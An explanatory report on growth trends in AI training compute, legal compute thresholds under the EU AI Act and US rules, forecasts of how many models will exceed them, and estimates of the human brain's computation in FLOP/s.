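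Developers now disclose less, which makes drift more likely. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI warns in a footnote to the trend of 4 to 5 times a year that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. If secretive developers keep extending their lead in efficiency, estimates based on benchmark scores will overstate their compute by more each year. But if developers keep their largest runs secret, the missing models will make growth look too slow. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the slow growth of their group of very large models.

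Even without drift, two years of data are too little to estimate the growth rate precisely. For the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, slightly larger than the drift in the example.

### The largest runs since 2025

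By 2025 many people believed that single training runs had stopped growing. GPT-4.5 had disappointed its users, and GPT-5 apparently used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The magazine Transformer describes this as a pause in pre-training that happened because companies did not have enough chips and new reasoning methods offered a cheaper way to improve a model. Epoch's Josh You told the magazine that making models 100 times larger every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. He did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

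The largest known runs across all companies did not pause in the same way. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, a growth rate of 3.9 times a year. But no larger run had been confirmed by September 2026, when growth of 4 times a year would have brought the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Whether recent models fall short of that depends heavily on how long their training lasted. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts:

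| Part | Growth per year | Share of growth in OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three.

Run length cannot keep growing like this. A run that starts earlier has more time but uses older chips and methods. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that the computation a dollar buys improves 1.35 times a year and methods improve 3 times a year, or 4.05 times together. For a run of L years that must end on a fixed date, effective compute is proportional to L / 4.05ᴸ. This is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate (90 percent interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

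The same analysis finds, from 38 large language models, that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow only through faster chips and more of them, by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

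The run-length trend implies that a leading model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months. A run of that length would put GPT-6 Astra at about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1.6 below the extrapolated record. If the run lasted 90 days, Astra would be almost 4 times below the record. Without knowing the length of the run, nobody outside OpenAI can tell from Astra whether growth has slowed.

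### Capacity and spending

The compute in the largest training run, the computing capacity of the industry and the money spent on it grow at different rates, and capacity can be measured in several ways. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling about every nine months. This measure counts the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

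The total stock of chips has grown somewhat faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports growth of 2.6 times over a year. The measures are not identical, but one would expect such a slowdown. If sales grow steadily by 2.5 times a year and few chips are retired, the stock's growth also settles at 2.5 times a year.

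Compute at individual companies and sites can grow faster than the world total. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. This was possible because OpenAI still used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

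*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of more than 500 machines, provides a longer record and found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. The doubling time for new chips is the same, but it measures a different quantity over a different period. The growth in supercomputer performance is close to the 2.4 times a year that the speed and number of chips contributed to the growth of training runs, which supports the conclusion that longer runs account for much of the remaining growth.

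Spending has grown more slowly than computation because chips keep improving. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI says chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so this spending buys roughly 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, close to the growth in chip sales.

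| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 |
| World stock of AI chips, during 2025 | 3 | 7.6 |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Cost of the largest training runs, since 2016 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
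| Capital spending by large cloud companies | 1.7 | 16 |

A forecaster who applied the growth rate for chip sales to the largest training run, or the reverse, would be off by 1.5 orders of magnitude after five years if both trends continued. Over that period, growth of 5x per year multiplies compute by about 3,100, while growth of 2.5x per year multiplies it by about 98.

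## Compute thresholds in law

Training compute has grown several-fold a year, but legislators have written fixed thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments. The amendments also did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

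American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that cross the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

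### Where the numbers came from

The AI Act's preamble says that compute helps to identify highly capable models, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The number may have been chosen to capture the leading models of the time. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when those models included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both just above the threshold. This fits the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

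The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP exceeded the training compute of every model then known, and the executive order used it only until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok-3 was the first model estimated to have crossed the threshold. Trump had already revoked the order when Grok-3 was released in February 2025.

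The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the reasoning behind a third, lower threshold. They suggest 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided that it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission wanted a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble. It calculated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and got figures from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

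The geometric mean of the eight models' training compute is 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission's round threshold of 10²³ is near the bottom of its own sample. Oddly, the model with the most parameters falls below the threshold, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while the model with the fewest is above it, because it was trained on 36 trillion. An earlier draft included several models below 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission dropped them because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research, and it changed the threshold as a result.

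### The developer's own estimate

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so it avoids most of the uncertainty that outsiders face. The guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method. They describe the same two formulas that Epoch uses: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation, and 6 × parameters × tokens.

The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure, so the true total can be about 0.15 orders of magnitude below that figure or 0.11 above it. The formula based on parameters and tokens only just meets this standard for the original transformer, where it overstates the total by 27 percent of the reported figure. The developer must also record its assumptions and give the total to two significant figures.

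With a permitted error of 30 percent, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ is compatible with a true value on either side of the threshold. Developers with estimates just below it must therefore keep monitoring their compute. The total can grow for years, because the European Commission counts everything the developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model.

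Decisions about what to count can matter more than the measurement error. As a general rule the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it excludes some large items:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that adjusts the parameters | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
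| Training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Training of a larger "parent" model used for distillation |
| | Evaluations, safety testing and auxiliary models such as reward models |

Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains another model of the same size on the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Training on the remaining trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer published the synthetic data, the compute used to generate it would no longer count toward the model's total, which could then fall below the threshold.

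If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training text for GPT-5, the same rules would count the operations that generated the text toward GPT-5's total, but not the operations that trained GPT-4.5.

Developers must estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

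### Models far from the line and models near it

A rough estimate is enough when a model's training compute is far from a legal threshold. One example is Thomson, a model that the information company Thomson Reuters released in 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that the final training run of the large version took three weeks and that the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 368 of them running at that speed for three weeks would perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

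The estimated total is 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 percent utilisation and 2.2 times higher, 6.6 × 10²³, at 44 percent. Both are at least 15 times below the European threshold. Even at 100 percent utilisation, which is impossible, the total would be almost 7 times below it. The reported cost is consistent with this estimate, since at most $450,000 for 185,000 chip-hours is at most about $2.40 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price.

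It is harder to decide what to add to that total. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba with 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, it used 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as Thomson Reuters's own run at 30 percent utilisation. The combined total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 2.4 times below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission tells developers to include the compute behind existing weights that they build on, but applies separate rules when one company modifies another's model. For Thomson Reuters the result is probably the same either way, because Alibaba would have needed about 94 trillion tokens to push the combined total over the threshold.

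Many other models are much closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's list, from about mid-2025, contains 33 models that Epoch estimates at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Epoch identified another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. It gives a figure for only 25 of the 33, and 9 of those are less than twice the threshold. One of the 9, Inflection-2, is listed because its developer reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law applies to models that used *more* than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer's figure does not show whether Inflection-2 is covered.

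Mistral Large 2, by the French company Mistral, is a typical borderline case. Epoch estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using details of an earlier model, the training cluster and benchmark scores. That is 0.32 orders of magnitude above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the same margin as for GPT-4. If the 90 percent interval extends a factor of 10 either way, the margin rule gives a chance of Φ(0.32 / 0.61) = 70 percent that the model is above the threshold.

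The table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision. The last column gives the lowest estimate at which an observer could be 95 percent sure that a model was above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the margin rule's assumptions, this estimate exceeds that threshold by half the width of its 90 percent interval.

| 90% interval | Chance that a model estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ is above 10²⁵ | Estimate needed for 95% confidence |
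|---|---|---|
| Within 30 percent | over 99% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Within a factor of 3 | 86% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Within a factor of 10 | 70% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Within a factor of 31 | 64% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

An outsider with a typical estimate therefore can't be confident that a model has crossed the European threshold until the estimate reaches the American threshold. This uncertainty matters more for enforcement than for compliance, which depends on the developer's own figure. The Commission can fine a company that fails to notify it, but it first has to suspect that the company was required to.

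The number of models above the threshold is more certain than the status of any one model. Epoch's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If all of them were too high by that much, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold and GPT-4 Turbo would be right at it, but the other models estimated this way would stay above it.

### Measure or first filter

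The Act treats training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP as a sign that a model is probably among the most advanced, although no change in capability or risk is known to occur at that point. The Act allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, for example with benchmark results, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

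Critics doubt even the weaker claim. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews their arguments, including one from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers compute thresholds shortsighted. She argues that risk does not rise steadily with training compute and that the relationship between the two keeps changing.

Algorithmic progress is one reason a model at a fixed compute threshold becomes more capable over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of 22 over the 2.8 years from December 2023 to October 2026. A developer could then match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from late 2023 with about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. To keep covering models as capable as those of 2023, legislators would have had to lower the threshold to roughly that level.

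To keep covering only the leading models, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would have had to grow 4.5 times a year. It would now be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 1,500 times higher than a threshold for constant capability. The European Commission leans towards a threshold that tracks the leading models, because it regards high-impact capabilities as a level that moves with the most advanced models. That is consistent with the Act's definition, but it means a model can leave the category when better models appear, even though it is no less dangerous, for example as a tool for building a weapon.

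Another criticism concerns compute spent after training, which none of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough computation at the time of use. A developer could then stay ten times below the European threshold with a model that performs like one ten times above it. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The user pays for the extra computation with every answer, so such a model is expensive to run at scale, but the expense would do little to prevent harm that takes only a few answers.

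Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to get a strong model with little training compute: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small model into a larger one.

Thomson is an example of the first approach. On its developer's own tests, it averaged 78.5 percent, against 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.0 for the model it started from. However, legal tasks make up a large part of those tests, and the average hides big differences, such as on coding, where Thomson scored 39.9 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 57.4. Chen and colleagues show that a company can build one of the best models in its own field with a training run far below any threshold, but not that it can build a model with the general abilities the Act is concerned with.

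Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, for example, argue that training compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do about the risks. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and developers plan it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but prefers it for now, because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can easily calculate.

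The defence of thresholds as a filter is convincing for models trained from scratch, where differences of several orders of magnitude in compute go with large differences in capability. It is weaker for derived models and models that use a lot of compute after training, because the filter misses some that deserve attention. The Commission's power to designate models makes up for this only if the Commission tests models below the threshold or learns about them from others. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are a useful pre-screen but not a system of regulation on their own.

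A compute threshold also stops being useful as a filter if more models exceed it than a regulator can examine.

### How many models the thresholds will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶ in April 2025. They project the total compute used for AI, assume that 30 to 40 percent of it trains models for release, and divide that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their forecasts for the end of 2028 are:

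| Threshold (FLOP) | Models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Raising a fixed compute threshold only temporarily limits how many models exceed it. In April 2025, about one-fifteenth as many models exceeded the higher power of ten as exceeded the lower one. By the end of 2028, based on these medians, half as many would.

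The growth rate in Kumar and Manning's forecast, 4.1 times a year, is a weighted average of two estimates. One source put the growth of AI compute at 3.4 times a year, and historical data on training compute gave 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, and they acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030, a range of 0.9 orders of magnitude in both years. The scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the frontier.

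Interpolating between Epoch's median figures gives about 120 models at the end of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 81. The forecasts are fairly close, but their agreement adds little confidence because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models, and both groups warn that their counts may be too low for thresholds far below the frontier.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the forecast for 2027 is on course, although that year is close. Epoch's mid-2025 list has two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch rates the second Speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. GPT-4.5 is also above 10²⁶ FLOP if the estimate based on its hardware is right, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra probably are too. That makes six, fewer than in Epoch's conservative scenario. Companies are known to have stopped saying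 how large their models are, which could explain the shortfall, but they may also have trained fewer very large models than expected.

The expected growth in the number of models above the European threshold has put pressure on the Commission to change it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably exclude Mistral Large 2, which has only a 13 percent chance of exceeding it.

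The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

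A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little change from year to year. But applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶, but 1.2 × 10²⁶ if it is Claude Mythos Preview's and the higher of the two outside estimates is right. A regulator could ask developers for their figures, but a company planning a new model would not know whether the rule would cover it unless the regulator published the largest figure.

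## How much computation the human brain performs

Researchers estimate the human brain's computation by asking how fast a computer would have to run to do everything the brain does. These estimates are rates, in FLOP/s, while training compute is a total. The brain doesn't work with floating-point numbers, so nobody can count its operations the way a developer can count those used to train a model. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, mostly because researchers disagree about which details of the brain matter.

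### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a part of the nervous system whose job he thought computers could already do. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, each reporting on edges and movement in a small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, writes that robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and that the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

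10⁶ patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had earlier scaled the retina figure by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

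*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviewed these and many other estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, after consultation with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith finds that the brain is 1,000 to 1 million times the size of the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, volume, energy use, number of neurons or number of connections between them.

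Moravec's starting figure is just as uncertain. The retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changing light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals in individual fibres, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, compared with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ from Moravec's figure.

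The higher range depends on some arbitrary choices, such as how many fibres each network predicts. One of the networks needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single fibre but only 2.2 × 10¹⁰ to predict 2,500, because the fibres share most of the calculation. Carlsmith assumed groups of 2,500, and smaller groups would have raised the estimate for the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that the brain needs more computation than other methods suggest.

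### Counting spikes at synapses

The most common method counts events in the brain. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. If each spike that arrives at a synapse takes a certain number of operations to imitate, then

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The table uses Carlsmith's low and high values, with the geometric mean of each pair in the middle.

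| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The low value of 1 FLOP per spike assumes that a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high value of 100 allows for more complicated behaviour at the synapse. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed for learning and for determining whether each neuron fires, and gets about the same range for both.

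The full range combines all the low values with each other and all the high values with each other, as if the errors always moved together. If the errors are independent, and each low and high value lies one standard deviation from the middle, the typical error is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the range narrows to between 6 × 10¹³ and 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999 with a much higher rate, multiplying 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith considers such rates far too high, partly because a study of the brain's energy supply found that an average of only 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10¹⁴, 200 times less. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil later estimated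 that a functional equivalent of the brain would need about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular personality would need up to 10¹⁹.

Estimates differ more because of the choice of model than because of the inputs. A simulation that must update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. Neurons may also do much of their computing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one neuron. Running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ neurons, though the researchers thought a smaller network might work. Dettmers (2015), disputing Kurzweil's figure, also arrived at about 10²¹ by including computation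 in dendrites. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons and 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules.

Carlsmith also applies the method to a computer chip to show how it can go wrong. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its speed at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 5.3 orders of magnitude too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, for instance if large groups of neurons all represent one quantity, or underestimate it if something besides spikes and synapses is essential.

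### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers an upper limit that does not depend on how neurons work. Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) discusses in connection with the brain, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

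20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Carlsmith cites a calculation by Sandberg that uses Landauer's principle to limit the brain to 1.6 × 10²² bit erasures per second. The calculation assumes 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which seems too low for body temperature, but correcting this would lower the limit by only 0.4 orders of magnitude. A bigger problem is that the principle limits how many bits a brain can erase, not how many FLOP a digital computer needs to do the same tasks. Carlsmith finds the limit persuasive but not conclusive.

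The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's connections each second. The few computers it examined performed about 590 FLOP per signal. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet this method.

| Method | Estimate (FLOP/s or similar operations) |
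|---|---|
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Spikes at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

The methods behind these ranges are not independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. The communication estimate also depends on the number of synapses. AI Impacts put that number at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and the firing rate at 0.1 to 2 a second, and multiplying these gives exactly its range for signals. The communication estimate therefore differs from Carlsmith's calculation mainly in using 590 FLOP per signal instead of 1 to 100. Many published estimates count spikes, and all of these assume that spikes are what matters. Carlsmith warns that if this assumption is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

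The retina method avoids that assumption but assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina. The retina is probably less able to learn than the rest of the brain, and signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction. Only the energy limit doesn't depend on such assumptions, but it is too high to help choose between the other estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He acknowledges that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

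### Whether brains and computers are comparable

Critics object that comparing brains with computers in FLOP/s makes no sense, because brains don't perform floating-point operations. Brains have no central clock, their signals are partly analogue and noisy, and memory and processing happen in the same place.

Carlsmith uses this analogy in his reply. He agrees that no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to a steel bridge, but says that someone who wants to build a brick bridge can still study the steel one and work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough. Similarly, he asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, however the brain performs them. His approach requires only that a computer can in principle perform those tasks.

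The reply makes the question meaningful, but it does not make the answer more accurate. A physical process that uses almost none of a neuron's resources may take a great deal of computation to simulate digitally, and Carlsmith lists this among the reasons his range could be too low. His answer is also an amount that would be enough, not necessarily the minimum. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells, and an engineer without that constraint might need far less computation.

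### Three claims

People have used estimates of the brain's computation to argue that hardware as fast as the brain exists, that a program with human abilities could run on it, and that someone will soon find such a program. The estimates support some of these claims much better than others.

The claim that fast enough hardware exists is the easiest to check with the margin rule. The table compares Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the peak speeds of a V100 and of the GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra. In one column, his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans one standard deviation either side of the central figure. The other column is based on a full 10 percent chance that the requirement exceeds 10²¹, which implies a typical error of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

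| Hardware | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Chance it is fast enough, error of 2 OOM | Chance, error of 4.7 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One V100 | 10¹⁴ | 31% | 42% |
| One Blackwell GPU | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 58% | 53% |
| A rack of 72 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 87% | 68% |
| 100,000 GPUs | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | over 99% | 87% |

The largest clusters are therefore probably fast enough, while for a single chip the estimate is little better than a coin toss.

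To run a program with human abilities, such hardware would also need enough memory and fast enough data movement, both of which Carlsmith's estimates assume. A single H100 has about the right speed, but if each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes one byte, the program needs 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it would fill 12,500. A large cluster has that much memory, so the estimate gives moderate support to the claim that the program could run, provided that the neural details it leaves out don't matter.

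The estimate is almost no evidence of how soon anyone will find the program. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing speed did not seem to be the main obstacle. Finding a program by training also takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, so later forecasters have instead used brain estimates to work out training requirements.

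Moravec argued that AI software improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, so computing power determines AI timelines. The history of deep learning gives this some support. Dettmers notes that solid ideas from the 1990s became practical only once researchers could run them on GPUs. But this is evidence about how research progresses, and the size of the brain estimate does not strengthen it.

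### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. By 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough to match his higher estimate of the brain's computing power, although its specialised arithmetic is less flexible than the general instructions he counted.

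Kurzweil was too optimistic about price. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020, but at the V100's price it bought about 10¹³, a thousand times less. If computation per dollar has since grown 30 percent a year, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³ in 2026, still 200 times less than he expected. Consumer graphics cards and less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap. However, ten H100s provide 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and rent for only about $20 an hour.

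The dates they predicted for human-level machines have not arrived yet. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, which left decades between the hardware and the software. Kurzweil has consistently said 2029, as he told O'Keefe in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reports that he also predicted a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid change, for around 2045, and that this date seems to rest largely on extrapolating hardware. In a Computerworld interview that Computerwoche also carried, Kurzweil said he conservatively expected scientists to have accurate, detailed simulations of all brain regions by the late 2020s.

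Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training them on large amounts of data, not by copying the brain region by region. These systems can write working software from a description in English, one of the tasks Carlsmith uses to illustrate human ability, but there is no agreement that they match people across the full range of mental work.

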